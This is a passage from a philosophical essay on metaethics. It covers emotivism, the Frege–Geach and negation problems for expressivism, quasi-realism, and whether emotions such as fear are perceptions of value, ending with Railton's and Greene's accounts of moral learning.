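Ayer supports the first premise by pointing out that a person can say some generally approved actions are wrong without contradicting himself. This would be a contradiction if "right" meant "generally approved of". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism*, Ayer took his chief argument largely from G. E. Moore, who used this kind of reasoning in 1903 to show that goodness is a property nobody can define. Moore thought people knew this property by intuition. Ayer replied that people's intuitions conflict and that no observation could show whose are correct, so by premise 3 there is nothing for them to be correct about.

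Premise 3 is a version of the verification principle, which few philosophers now accept. Neither observation nor logic seems to establish the principle itself. Ayer could offer it as a definition of factual meaning, but then nobody has to adopt it. He also never managed to state it precisely. His first version counted a statement as testable if, together with other premises, it implied an observation that those premises did not imply alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every statement passes this test. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" implies that the kettle is hot, given the extra premise that if the Absolute is lazy, the kettle is hot. Ayer revised the principle in 1946, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that almost every statement passes the revised version too.

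Without the verification principle, Ayer's argument no longer leads to emotivism. Moore's view and error theory both become possible again. Ayer's complaint about conflicting intuitions still gives some reason to doubt that anyone knows what is good, but it doesn't show that "good" describes nothing. The first premise can also be questioned. If naturalist realists are right, goodness could be a natural property even though people can deny this without contradicting themselves, just as they could once deny that water is H₂O. Later emotivists therefore relied on other considerations, especially Hume's claim that moral judgements move people to act and beliefs alone do not.

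### Stevenson on emotive meaning

Moore also objected that subjectivists cannot account for disagreement about value. Ayer admits that on his theory, too, a man who calls thrift a virtue does not contradict one who calls it a vice, but replies that people never really dispute about value. When they seem to, he thinks, they are disputing facts, such as what somebody intended or what an action will lead to. If they still differ after agreeing about the facts, they have no arguments left and turn to abuse.

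This is hard to believe. Two doctors could agree about a dying patient's pain, prognosis and wishes and still disagree about whether it would be wrong to help him die. They would probably then compare the case with others, and might never insult each other.

Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), gives a better account of disagreement. He accepts three requirements on any analysis of "good". People must be able to disagree intelligently about what is good. Goodness must have a kind of "magnetism", so that someone who recognises a thing as good becomes more inclined to favour it. The scientific method alone must not be enough to discover what is good.

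Stevenson thinks an analysis can meet all three requirements if it stops treating value judgements as mainly descriptive. People use words to convey beliefs, but also to vent feelings and to influence each other. Some words are especially suited to this second use because past usage has given them a lasting tendency to produce feelings in people, which is their emotive meaning. "Elderly spinster" and "old maid" describe the same woman, but she will be much more offended by the second. "This is good" means something like "I do like this; do so as well", although Stevenson thinks the command is too blunt, because nobody can start liking something just by trying. He compares calling something good to a mother telling her children that "we all like to be neat". She knows that they don't, and hopes that saying so will make it true.

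He then distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when one believes something and another disbelieves it. They disagree in attitude (in 1937 his term was "interest") when one favours something, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. If one friend wants to go to the cinema tonight and another to the symphony, they disagree in attitude, even if neither has said anything false.

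The friends can also give reasons. One mentions that Garbo is in the film, and the other that Toscanini is conducting, each hoping to change what the other wants. Stevenson thinks facts support value judgements in this way, much as "we'll catch cold" supports "close the door" without being evidence that the command is true. Facts can resolve such a disagreement only when the difference in attitude depends on a difference in belief. If a sympathetic man and a cold one agree about everything a public dole would do, they may still disagree about whether it would be good. The sympathetic man might win the other over by movingly describing the lives of the poor, but Stevenson does not count this as a rational method.

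Stevenson explains how people can argue about value, but the evidence he describes for a value judgement isn't the kind the third test requires. On his account, facts change a person's verdict by changing what the person favours, without making the verdict more likely to be true. News that a mushroom is poisonous, for example, changes what a walker wants to eat. Yet people who change their minds about value often think they were mistaken before. Richard Brandt pointed out in 1959 that a man who hated peas as a child doesn't think he was wrong about peas, but if he once thought divorce wicked and no longer does, he thinks he was wrong about that.

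### The Frege–Geach problem

Emotivists explain what someone does by saying that lying is wrong. But people also use the words "lying is wrong" inside longer sentences, where they do not condemn anything. Peter Geach made this into an objection, which philosophers call the Frege–Geach problem because he drew on the logician Gottlob Frege. His own example, in *Assertion* (1965), concerns tormenting a cat. The usual version is about lying:

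1. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid because it has the form of modus ponens (if P then Q; P; so Q). According to the emotivist, a person who asserts the second premise expresses disapproval of lying. But a person can assert the first premise without disapproving of lying. A man who trains spies and sees nothing wrong with lying might accept the first premise because he thinks getting someone to do a thing is never better or worse than doing it yourself.

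If the meaning of "lying is wrong" is to express disapproval, the words mean one thing in the second premise and something else in the first. The argument would then equivocate, like this one: if Sam is at the bank, his feet are wet; Sam is at the bank; so his feet are wet. That argument fails if "bank" means the side of a river in the first premise and a place that lends money in the second. Geach insists that the reasoning in his example works only if "bad" means the same thing every time it occurs.

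An emotivist might answer that everyone has this problem. Someone who says "if it is raining, the match is off" doesn't assert that it is raining, yet nobody thinks that "it is raining" changes its meaning there. Frege's point was that a sentence can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. But this helps the emotivist only if "lying is wrong" has a content even when nobody is asserting it, as "it is raining" does. The early emotivists had described only what the speaker does with "lying is wrong", so they had nothing to put in the conditional. Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, remarks that Ayer's "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common". "If lying is common, your brother probably lies" makes sense, but "if dammit, lying, your brother probably lies" does not.

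R. M. Hare gave emotivists one encouraging precedent by arguing that commands stand in logical relations although they are neither true nor false. From "if it is raining, take an umbrella" and "it is raining", the command "take an umbrella" seems to follow. So logic may apply to more than statements of fact. But a command fits only into the second half of a conditional, and Geach's example needs a value judgement in the first half.

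Hare's successors usually call themselves expressivists. They explain the meaning of a value judgement by the attitude it expresses, which need not be a feeling. To answer Geach, they need a rule for working out the attitude any complex sentence expresses from the attitudes expressed by the simple sentences it contains. They also have to show that anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects the conclusion has inconsistent attitudes.

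### Attitudes towards combinations of attitudes

In 1984 Simon Blackburn proposed that the conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* explains that someone who asserts Geach's first premise approves of letting disapproval of getting your brother to lie "follow upon" disapproval of lying. The spy trainer can approve of this without disapproving of lying. But suppose a woman has this approval, disapproves of lying, and does not disapprove of getting her brother to lie. Her attitudes clash, and Blackburn says she has a "fractured sensibility".

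Critics accept that something is wrong with Blackburn's reasoner but deny that she has made a logical mistake. A man who approves of saving money every month and never saves any fails by his own standards, but he hasn't contradicted himself. She seems to fail in the same way, since she approves of having a certain combination of attitudes and doesn't have it. But someone who accepts both of Geach's premises and denies the conclusion has made a logical mistake, whatever combinations of attitudes he approves of.

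The proposal also risks counting consistent sentences as contradictions. "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" is an odd thing to say, because the second clause undermines the first. But it isn't a contradiction, since laughing could be wrong without the speaker believing it. It would be a contradiction if a clash between expressed attitudes were enough for logical inconsistency. Expressivists can reply that only some of the attitudes a speaker expresses belong to the meaning of the sentence, but then they have to say which ones and why.

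### Gibbard's worlds and norms

Allan Gibbard's 1990 answer gives value judgements something that behaves like content. Philosophers often represent a belief by the possible worlds consistent with it. Believing that it is raining, for example, rules out every world in which it is dry. Gibbard pairs every possible world with every complete system of norms, meaning one that classifies every act as forbidden, required or merely permitted. Making a judgement, factual or evaluative, means ruling out some of these pairs.

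A small model shows how this works. Suppose there are only two kinds of act, lying and getting your little brother to lie, and a system of norms either forbids or permits each. That gives four systems. Suppose also that the only factual question is whether Tom lied to his mother this morning. That gives two possible worlds, and so eight pairs of a world and a system. Whether Tom lied doesn't affect whether the three sentences in Geach's argument hold, so each row below covers two pairs.

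| System of norms | "Lying is wrong" | "Getting your brother to lie is wrong" | "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: forbids both | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| B: forbids only lying | Left open | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| C: forbids only getting him to lie | Ruled out | Left open | Left open |
| D: forbids neither | Ruled out | Ruled out | Left open |

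The last column follows from Gibbard's rule for conditionals. "If P then Q" leaves open every pair that P rules out and every pair that Q leaves open. P rules out C and D, and Q leaves open A and C, so the conditional leaves open A, C and D. Because it rules out only B, the spy trainer can accept it and continue to accept D, which permits lying.

Adding the premise that lying is wrong rules out C and D. Only A is left, and A forbids getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepted both premises but denied the conclusion would also have to rule out A, leaving nothing. For Gibbard, this makes the argument valid. There is also no equivocation, because "lying is wrong" has the same content in both premises.

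The worlds matter when people combine facts with values. "Tom lied this morning" rules out the four pairs in which he told the truth. Adding "lying is wrong" leaves only the two pairs in which Tom lied and the norms are A or B. Tom did something wrong in both, so that conclusion follows too.

Gibbard's model accounts for the logic very well, but it doesn't explain what it is to rule out a system of norms. He thinks this is a non-cognitive state, and in 2003 he replaced the norms with plans, which makes it clearer why the state should influence action. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a realist could use the same pairs. A realist who isn't sure which acts have the property of wrongness could treat A, B, C and D as four hypotheses about it, and ruling out C would be an ordinary belief. To defend expressivism, Gibbard also has to describe the attitudes and explain why they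 conflict when the model implies they do.

### The negation problem

This is difficult even for the word "not". Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that murder is wrong", each giving the sentence a different meaning. Schroeder (2008) develops the problem in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation* and proposes the solution shown in the right-hand column.

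| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval | Schroeder's version |
|---|---|---|
| Jon does not think that murder is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murder | Jon is not for blaming for murder |
| Jon thinks that murder is not wrong | ? | Jon is for not blaming for murder |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering | Jon is for blaming for not murdering |

The first sentence is true if Jon is a baby and has no views about murder. The second means that he thinks murder is permissible, and the third that he thinks people have a duty to commit it. "Jon disapproves of murder" has only two places for a "not", and neither gives a translation of the second sentence.

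Schroeder shows that finding something else for Jon to disapprove of cannot work. Most people think that wearing a hat is neither wrong nor obligatory. Suppose that "wearing a hat is not wrong" expressed disapproval of something incompatible with wearing a hat, and that "not wearing a hat is not wrong" expressed disapproval of something incompatible with not wearing one. The two disapproved things would then be incompatible with each other. The expressivist needs disapproving of incompatible things to be inconsistent, so anyone who thought hats optional would be contradicting himself.

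Expressivists can instead introduce another attitude, tolerance, and say that Jon tolerates murder. But they have to explain why it is inconsistent to both tolerate and disapprove of something. Believing that it is raining conflicts with believing that it isn't, and intending to go to Paris tonight conflicts with intending not to, because in each case a single attitude has two incompatible contents. Tolerance and disapproval are supposed to be two different attitudes towards the same thing, so declaring that they conflict assumes what expressivists need to explain. Schroeder compares this with a person who believes in two unrelated properties, permissibility and impermissibility, and simply announces that nothing can logically have both.

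Schroeder thinks the other expressivists all do something like this. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons introduce a new kind of attitude for every way of combining sentences, which leads to infinitely many attitudes and infinitely many unexplained conflicts. Gibbard's plan-based version has a further difficulty. His ideal planners have always decided either to do a thing or not to do it, so in his model, thinking that murder is permissible is the same as thinking that it is obligatory. James Dreier suggested allowing the planners to be indifferent, which is different from being undecided. This separates the two thoughts, but Schroeder objects that it still doesn't explain why the attitudes conflict.

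Schroeder's own solution divides disapproval into two parts. To think that murder is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for murder, and being for something is a general positive attitude that tends to make a person do it. This provides a third place for the "not". It also explains the conflict, because being for blaming and being for not blaming are the same attitude towards incompatible things. Rules for "and" and "or" follow easily, and he can use them to show that Geach's argument is valid.

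The solution becomes much less attractive when a sentence mixes facts with values, as in "either Tom lied or it is wrong to punish him". The two halves can combine only if they express the same sort of attitude. Schroeder therefore has to treat the belief that grass is green as the attitude of being for proceeding as if grass is green. This makes factual beliefs a kind of practical attitude too, although non-cognitivists began by separating value judgements from factual beliefs. He also finds that the theory can't deal with tense or words such as "might". *Being For* (2008) concludes that expressivism is "coherent and interesting, but false".

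Pérez Carballo, in *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, argues that cognitivists have the problem too, unless the truth conditions of beliefs can explain which beliefs follow from which. This is a reasonable challenge, since Schroeder takes it for granted that beliefs with incompatible contents conflict. But cognitivists need this assumption only for belief, where everybody already accepts it, whereas expressivists need it for an attitude they introduced to solve the problem.

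### Inferential expressivism

A more recent approach starts from assent and dissent. In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021), Incurvati and Schlöder propose that the meaning of a word consists in rules about which attitudes a person may infer from which. Anyone who assents to "John is a bachelor" is committed to assenting to "John is unmarried". This rule leads from assent to assent. The rules for "wrong" lead from one kind of attitude to another:

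1. From disapproval of an act, infer assent to "the act is wrong".
2. From assent to "the act is wrong", infer disapproval of the act.

These rules describe what a person is committed to, and don't predict what attitudes she will have. Someone who assents to "lying is wrong" may not actually disapprove of lying. But if somebody points out the inference, she has to disapprove of lying or admit a mistake.

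On this view, "wrong" can occur inside a longer sentence because it is an ordinary predicate in what a person assents to. When Jon assents to "murder is not wrong", the "not" works as it does in "grass is not green". The meaning of "not" includes the rule that anyone who assents to "not P" is committed to dissenting from P. So if Jon assents to both "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong", he is committed to assenting to and dissenting from the same thing, which is inconsistent.

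Incurvati and Schlöder assume that assent and dissent conflict, and Schroeder would ask why. They answer that every theory has to start with some conflict it doesn't explain. Schroeder, for example, can't say why believing incompatible things is inconsistent while wondering about them isn't. People also express assent and dissent whenever they answer a question with "yes" or "no", so philosophers didn't invent these attitudes to rescue a theory.

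They also add a third attitude, weak assent, which people express by answering "perhaps". It lets them distinguish "murder might be wrong" from "murder is wrong", which Schroeder's theory fails to do. Someone who says that murder might be wrong is not committed to disapproving of it. They developed the approach further in their book *Reasoning with Attitude* (2023).

This seems to be a better answer to Geach than Blackburn's, and it relies on fewer unexplained conflicts than Horgan and Timmons's account. Its weak point is the attitude of disapproval. If disapproval is a feeling, the first rule looks wrong. A dinner guest may wince at a remark he knows was harmless, and he has no reason to infer that it was wrong. Incurvati and Schlöder use "disapproval" only as a label for whatever attitude "wrong" expresses, so they can deny that a wince counts. But then they need to say what the attitude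 is without defining it as the judgement that something is wrong.

### Expressivists who accept truth and knowledge

Ayer said that value judgements are neither true nor false, but most of his successors do not. Many of them accept minimalism about truth, the view that calling a statement true adds nothing to the statement. "It is true that teasing the cat is wrong" then means only that teasing the cat is wrong, so an expressivist who disapproves of teasing the cat can say both.

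Blackburn made this part of a programme he called quasi-realism. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), quasi-realists try to explain everything about moral practice that seems to favour cognitivism without giving up non-cognitivism. They can allow that there are moral truths and that people sometimes get them wrong. On their view, when Ruth worries that she may be mistaken about the remark, she is worrying that she would judge it differently if she were better informed or less tired, and she approves of judging it in that improved state. They can also allow that she knows the remark was cruel, if she reached her verdict in a way they endorse and no improvement would overturn it.

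Some expressivists hoped that minimalism would also solve Geach's problem. If "lying is wrong" is true exactly when lying is wrong, perhaps it can go into conditionals like any other sentence. Dreier replied by inventing the word "hiyo". Suppose that people who want Bob's attention first shout "Hiyo, Bob!" and later say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, and a minimalist could say that it is true exactly when Bob is hiyo, but nobody knows what "if Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about" would mean. So expressivists who accept minimalism must still explain what value judgements mean in conditionals.

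Minimalism about truth does make it harder to say what distinguishes expressivism from realism. In 2004 Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism. Once an expressivist has accepted moral truth in the minimal sense, she can accept moral facts, since "it is a fact that lying is wrong" need only mean that lying is wrong. The same treatment seems to work for moral properties, and even for moral beliefs, if having a belief is just being disposed to assert something sincerely. She then agrees with every sentence a realist would use to state realism. She no longer fits the usual definition of non-cognitivism, which holds that value judgements are not beliefs and cannot be true. Her value judgements may even pass all four tests for a cognitive faculty, as long as "represents", "error", "evidence" and "knowledge" have minimal senses.

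According to hybrid theories, a value judgement expresses both a belief and an attitude. On one version, if a woman disapproves of exactly those acts that cause needless pain, then when she calls lying wrong, she expresses the belief that lying causes needless pain. Such beliefs have ordinary logical relations, which helps hybrid theorists answer Geach's argument. But if a speaker's attitudes determine what she means by "wrong", a change in them halfway through an argument will make her equivocate after all.

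Dreier suggests that realists and expressivists differ in how they explain what it is to make a value judgement. A realist explaining what it is for Ruth to think that the remark was wrong will at some point mention wrongness, because her thought is about it, while an expressivist will mention only Ruth's attitudes and what they lead her to do. This seems to be the right place to look for the difference. It also shows that the minimal senses of the four tests are too weak to settle whether people recognise value. A person who recognises that a kettle is boiling does so partly because it is boiling. Being entitled to say "it is true that the remark was wrong" doesn't show that the remark's wrongness helped to explain why Ruth thinks it was wrong.

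Geach's argument does not show this either. It refutes the idea that value judgements are only outbursts, because nobody can draw a conclusion from "dammit". But people reason just as strictly with things that detect nothing. A traveller can work out that her plans for Tuesday are inconsistent, and an atheist can correct a theologian's logic. Mark Kalderon, a moral fictionalist, holds that moral sentences describe moral properties, as realists think, so their logic raises no special problem, but that accepting them is not believing them. Incurvati and Schlöder likewise think their rules for "wrong" are compatible with moral realism but do not depend on it. Logic can show a person who condemns lying and accepts Geach's conditional that she must also condemn getting her brother to lie. But all four systems of norms in Gibbard's model are consistent, including the one that forbids nothing, so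 logic alone gives her no reason to choose one over another.

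## Emotion as a way of recognising value

Hume and the emotivists held that passions represent nothing. If they were right, value judgements that come from feeling don't come from a cognitive faculty. But perhaps some feelings are themselves a way of recognising value. Unlike a cramp in her leg, Ruth's wince is directed at something, and she may say it was misplaced if she learns about the brothers' running joke.

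### Brentano and Scheler

Franz Brentano thought that feelings could be correct or incorrect. In *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1889), he divided mental states into three classes. Ideas only put something before the mind, such as a winged horse. Judgements accept or reject it. Love and hate are attitudes for or against it, and Brentano used the terms for all such attitudes, including desire and grief. An idea is neither correct nor incorrect. But if one person affirms that there are winged horses and another denies it, one of them is correct, and Brentano thought the same about love and hate. He defined the good as what it is correct to love, and the better as what it is correct to prefer.

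This lets feelings be wrong without turning them into beliefs, but Brentano still had to explain how people know which of their loves are correct. He again compared love with judgement. Some judgements are mere habit, while others, such as that nothing can both exist and not exist, are self-evident to the person making them. Similarly, he thought, a liking for a certain food is blind, but people experience their love of knowledge and their preference for joy over sadness as correct. He thought that if another species disliked our food, we would call this a difference in taste, but if it loved error and hated insight, we would call its love of error perverse.

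They might call our love of insight perverse, and be just as certain. Street's evolutionary argument applies here, since natural selection could have made each species feel that its own loves were correct. Few value judgements even seem self-evident. Ruth cannot tell whether her wince was correct by attending to it, because its correctness depends on what the brothers said to each other an hour earlier.

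Max Scheler, in *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–16), distinguished two kinds of feeling. An ache is a state, while suffering, tolerating or even enjoying the ache is a feeling directed at it. Scheler held that only directed feeling gives access to values, and that the intellect can no more grasp them than the ear can perceive colour. He thought that people discover how values rank by preferring some to others. The agreeable ranks lowest, followed by health and vitality, then beauty, justice and knowledge, and finally the holy. He also distinguished feeling a value from responding to it emotionally. A widower, for example, may feel how great his loss is and be distressed that he cannot grieve as much as it warrants.

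Scheler could say that people who disagree with his ranking are blind to some values, but he had no independent way of telling who was blind. A colour-blind man can check that he is colour-blind by watching several strangers separately sort red and green wool that all looks the same to him, and finding that they sort it the same way. People from different traditions don't agree like this about how the holy compares with the beautiful.

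### Fear as a perception of danger

Many recent philosophers who think that people recognise value through emotion compare emotion with sight, and reject two other theories. William James held in 1884 that fear is the feeling of bodily changes, such as a racing heart, that follow the perception of something dangerous. This doesn't explain why someone who fears a harmless spider seems to be mistaken, because a racing heart isn't mistaken about anything. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identified emotions with judgements, so that fearing a dog is judging it to be dangerous. Tappolet (2016) objects that babies and animals can feel fear but can't make these judgements. The judgement theory also implies that a man who fears a spider while judging it harmless is contradicting himself, but he doesn't seem that irrational.

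Tappolet proposes instead that fear is a perceptual experience of something as fearsome. A person can have this experience without the concept of the fearsome, just as she can see a shade of blue she has no concept for. Like sight, fear is conscious, arises without a decision and usually responds to what is happening around the person. It also comes in degrees, which can match degrees of danger. Tappolet borrows an example from C. D. Broad, who thought that intense fear might be appropriate towards a furious bull but not towards a mildly irritated cow. Fear can also be incorrect, because the thing feared may not be fearsome.

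Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, relies especially on the fact that people can still fear what they believe is harmless. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. Döring compares this with Catherine Elgin's example of Fiona, who has studied frogs carefully and is convinced that they are harmless, but still sees them as dangerous. Since someone might dismiss Fiona's fear as a phobia, Döring adds an example from Hume, in which a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage trembles although he knows that the cage will hold. If the man's fear were a belief that he might fall, he would have contradictory beliefs. Döring thinks that the fear conflicts with his belief without contradicting it because, as with a perception, its content only appears true and he need not accept it.

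This is a good argument against the judgement theory, but it doesn't show that fear is a perception. A smoker's craving also persists after he has decided that cigarettes are worthless. The comparison with sight depends more on the claim that the fear felt by the man in the cage is mistaken, as the viewer's visual impression is, while the craving is not.

If emotions are like perceptions, they can also support judgements. Döring says people normally trust their emotions, as they do their eyesight, until they suspect something is misleading them. Someone who sees an adult harshly punish a toddler for dropping an ice cream becomes indignant and accepts that the punishment is unjust, without inferring it from anything. According to Tappolet, an emotion gives the matching judgement prima facie justification, which other evidence can defeat. Sometimes the emotion is right and the considered judgement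 is wrong, as when a woman feels afraid on a dark street that she has wrongly judged to be safe.

Tappolet admits that prima facie justification is easy to get. A man brought up to fear people from the next valley has it, at least until he finds out how he acquired the fear. Döring leaves open when someone may take an emotion at face value, and much of the dispute about whether people can know values through emotion concerns this question.

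Döring also argues that emotion can supply something that inference cannot. If a friend doesn't find a man's behaviour amusing, one can only point out its features, such as how absurdly the man exaggerates everything. The friend might infer from these that other people would probably be amused, but still not see the behaviour as amusing. Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, describes a similar intuition, that someone who had never been amused would not really know what an amusing thing is, however much people told him. This is convincing about amusement but much less so about danger, since, as Döring grants, it is easier to infer that a gorilla whose cage is open is dangerous.

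Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, denies that emotional feelings represent anything. The visual experience of an apple presents itself as being of an apple, but the edgy sensation in a frightened person's guts and limbs does not present itself as being of danger. Döring, following Peter Goldie, had already held that fear involves a feeling directed at the thing feared, as well as any bodily sensations. Whiting rejects this kind of view because he finds no such feeling when he attends to what fear is like. Tappolet, however, observes that the best way to convey disgust at a carcass is to describe the carcass and its worms. Introspection seems unlikely to settle this. But even if Whiting is right about feelings, an episode of fear also includes thoughts and perceptions, which could represent the danger.

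The perceptual theory appeals to realists partly because emotions both present things as good or bad and move people to act. *Normativity, Realism, and Emotional Experience* uses this to answer Mackie's argument from queerness by placing the motivating force in the person's sensibility, so the facts that sensibility responds to need no strange power to motivate.

### Asking for reasons

Michael Brady concludes that emotions do not justify value judgements in the way that sight justifies beliefs about what we see. If someone asks Ruth why she thinks the kettle is boiling, she can say that she sees it boiling, and in normal conditions that is enough. But "I admire her" isn't enough to explain why she thinks Sarah is admirable, because the next question will be why she admires her. If the reason is that Sarah nursed her father for six years, that fact seems to support the judgement by itself,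 and the admiration looks superfluous.

Tappolet replies that this difference comes more from the nature of values than from the nature of emotions. A dog is fearsome because of other features, such as sharp teeth and a short temper, so these features are reasons to see it as fearsome. She adds that an emotion, like a belief, can be accurate before anyone knows whether it is justified, so it can already inform someone about a value. This second reply is too weak, because a lucky guess can also be accurate, and the fourth test for a cognitive faculty requires more than accuracy.

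Yip's *Emotion as High-Level Perception* defends the perceptual theory by comparing emotion with high-level perception, in which people perceive things as belonging to a kind, not only as having colours and shapes. A birdwatcher may see at once that a small brown bird is a chiffchaff. One can sensibly ask her how she knows, and she might answer that its legs are dark, but she didn't have to infer the species from the legs. This makes Brady's contrast less sharp. But other people can check whether the bird is a chiffchaff by catching and examining it, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for Sarah.

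According to *Emotional Insight* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2016), Brady's own proposal is that emotions motivate people to look for considerations that show whether things are as they emotionally appear, such as whether the bull is dangerous or the comment insulting. On this view, Ruth's wince is more a prompt to check whether the remark was cruel than a perception that it was. Checking can give her a better understanding of why the remark was cruel than perception alone would. It can also mislead her, because people tend to look for reasons that confirm what they already feel.

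### Responding to value already grasped

Deonna and Teroni, in *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, agree that people apprehend values through emotions, but think the perceptual theory is wrong to make value part of what an emotion is about. A belief that it is raining is about rain, not truth, but it is correct only if it is true that it is raining, because believing something is taking it to be true. Similarly, they say, anger at a remark is about the remark, and being angry is a way of taking it to be offensive. Brentano understood love and hate in much the same way. Deonna and Teroni describe emotions as attitudes that people feel in their bodies.

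Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, accepts that emotions are evaluative attitudes but denies that people discover values through them. Müller has two arguments:

1. "Why are you angry about her remark?" asks for the considerations in light of which someone is angry. It makes no sense to ask in this way why someone perceives a thing, or why someone notices or discovers it. One can ask only what caused the discovery. So anger is a response and not a kind of discovery.
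2. It is incoherent to say that Sam is angry about Sally's remark, but not because it seems even remotely offensive to him. So Sam must be angry because the remark seems offensive. If that is his reason for being angry, he was aware of the apparent offence independently of his anger.

On Müller's view, anger acknowledges an offence that the angry person has already recognised. This fits an example that Deonna and Teroni use for the opposite purpose. A woman out hunting sees an indistinct shape, hears heavy breathing and learns from the gamekeeper that a wild boar is about to attack her. They say her fear then allows her to apprehend the boar's dangerousness. But if she knows that the boar is about to attack her, she seems to know already that it is dangerous.

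The second argument is less convincing in other cases. People sometimes become angry during a conversation and only work out on the way home what was offensive about it. Müller could say that they had dimly registered the offence. A defender of the perceptual theory could say that they registered it by becoming angry, and that "he is angry because it seems offensive to him" describes one state in two ways. Müller's example shows that the anger and the appearance of offence go together, but it doesn't clearly show which comes first.

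If Müller is right, people need some way other than emotion to recognise value. They might use ordinary judgement, as in the case of the boar, or what Scheler called the feeling of value, which would still be a feeling but not an emotion. Whether people can still recognise value when their emotions are impaired is partly an empirical question, and patients with brain injuries provide some evidence.

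### Fitting emotions

An emotion can be criticised as unfitting, imprudent or immoral. Fear makes a climber's hands shake on a narrow ledge, so she would be better off without it, but the ledge is still dangerous. A joke at a funeral may be so funny that mourners have to leave, although they think it would be wrong to laugh. In 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson used cases like these to distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is prudent or moral. Fear is fitting if its object is fearsome, and amusement is fitting if its object is funny. They used the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is unfitting from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it.

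The distinction creates a difficulty for anyone who defines a valuable thing as an appropriate object of some emotion. Suppose a dictator will shoot anyone who fails to admire him. His subjects have an excellent reason to admire him, but this doesn't make him admirable. Defenders of the definition must count only reasons that bear on whether an emotion fits its object, and they must identify those reasons without already assuming which things are admirable.

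Fear is the easiest emotion to check for correctness, because people can find out how likely a ledge is to crumble without relying on anyone's fear. To check whether a joke is funny, they can only tell it to more people or think about it again. The fact that emotions have standards of correctness therefore doesn't settle whether value realism is true. Deonna and Teroni say that these standards rule out only strong forms of subjectivism, and are compatible with both realism and sophisticated dispositional theories.

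### Affect as a learning system

Another objection to the perceptual theory, from Bennett Helm, is that fearing a spider one knows to be harmless is in some way irrational, while seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal is not. Tappolet answers that people can change their emotional dispositions over time but can do very little about how the lines look. Young rhesus monkeys, for example, come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys react to them with fear. It therefore makes sense to expect someone with a misplaced fear to try to change it.

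Peter Railton has a theory of how such changes happen. In the abstract of Railton (2014), *The affective dog and its rational tale*, he contrasts the view that moral intuitions are fast, automatic, "button-pushing" responses with research suggesting that the affective system, which produces feelings and evaluations, is a flexible learning system. It predicts how good or bad the outcome of an action will be, compares the prediction with what happens and revises its evaluation. The simplest version of this uses one equation:

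new evaluation = old evaluation + learning rate × (outcome − old evaluation)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a new teacher makes a sarcastic remark to a pupil who arrives late. She expects this to go moderately well, at 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. But the pupil is close to tears and the class goes quiet, which she experiences as −6. If the same thing happens three times and her learning rate is 0.2, her evaluation of such remarks changes as follows.

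| Occasion | Expected | Outcome | Prediction error | New evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −6 | −10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | −8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −6 | −6.4 | −0.88 |

By the fourth late pupil, sarcasm feels slightly wrong to her before she speaks, though she may not be able to explain why. If the outcomes stay the same, her evaluation will keep moving towards −6 in smaller and smaller steps.

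Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, thinks actual learning is much richer than this. He describes research on rats that have explored a maze. When a rat approaches a junction, activity in its mental map briefly runs ahead down each available path. While it rests, the activity includes routes it has never taken, some of them short cuts. Railton proposes that people likewise simulate what an action would lead to and, through empathy, what it would be like for others. He cites evidence that infants evaluate people and actions from a standpoint that isn't simply their own. On this account, people need no special moral faculty, and they can learn to disagree with the norms of their own community.

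Railton says such learning counts as moral only if it produces evaluations that are impartial, general and consistent, do not depend on special authority, guide thought and action, and take account of harm and benefit to everyone affected. He takes these criteria from features that rival moral theories share.

### Greene on bad data and bad training

Joshua Greene accepts most of this account of learning but is less optimistic about what people learn. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of learner. A model-based learner represents what its actions lead to, as a rat does when it has a map of a maze. A model-free learner only attaches good or bad feelings to actions in certain settings, as the teacher in the table does. Model-free learning takes much less computation but is inflexible. In one experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food,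 let it eat until it loses interest in food, and put it back by the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because pressing still feels good to it even though it no longer wants the food.

Greene thinks that many moral intuitions come from model-free learning. Most people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but more acceptable to turn the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Greene suggests that pushing people feels terrible because in ordinary life it hurts them and almost never saves five lives. If so, the intuition is like the rat's urge to press the lever. He calls this a problem of bad data, because people learned the intuition from cases unlike the one they are judging.

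The comparison with the rat isn't quite fair to people who refuse to push. The rat gets nothing it wants from pressing the lever, but these people may still care about not using a man to stop a trolley after considering all the consequences. Greene can call their intuition a misfire only if he assumes that consequences alone matter, which they dispute. His point is stronger against someone who relies on the intuition but cannot say what is wrong with pushing.

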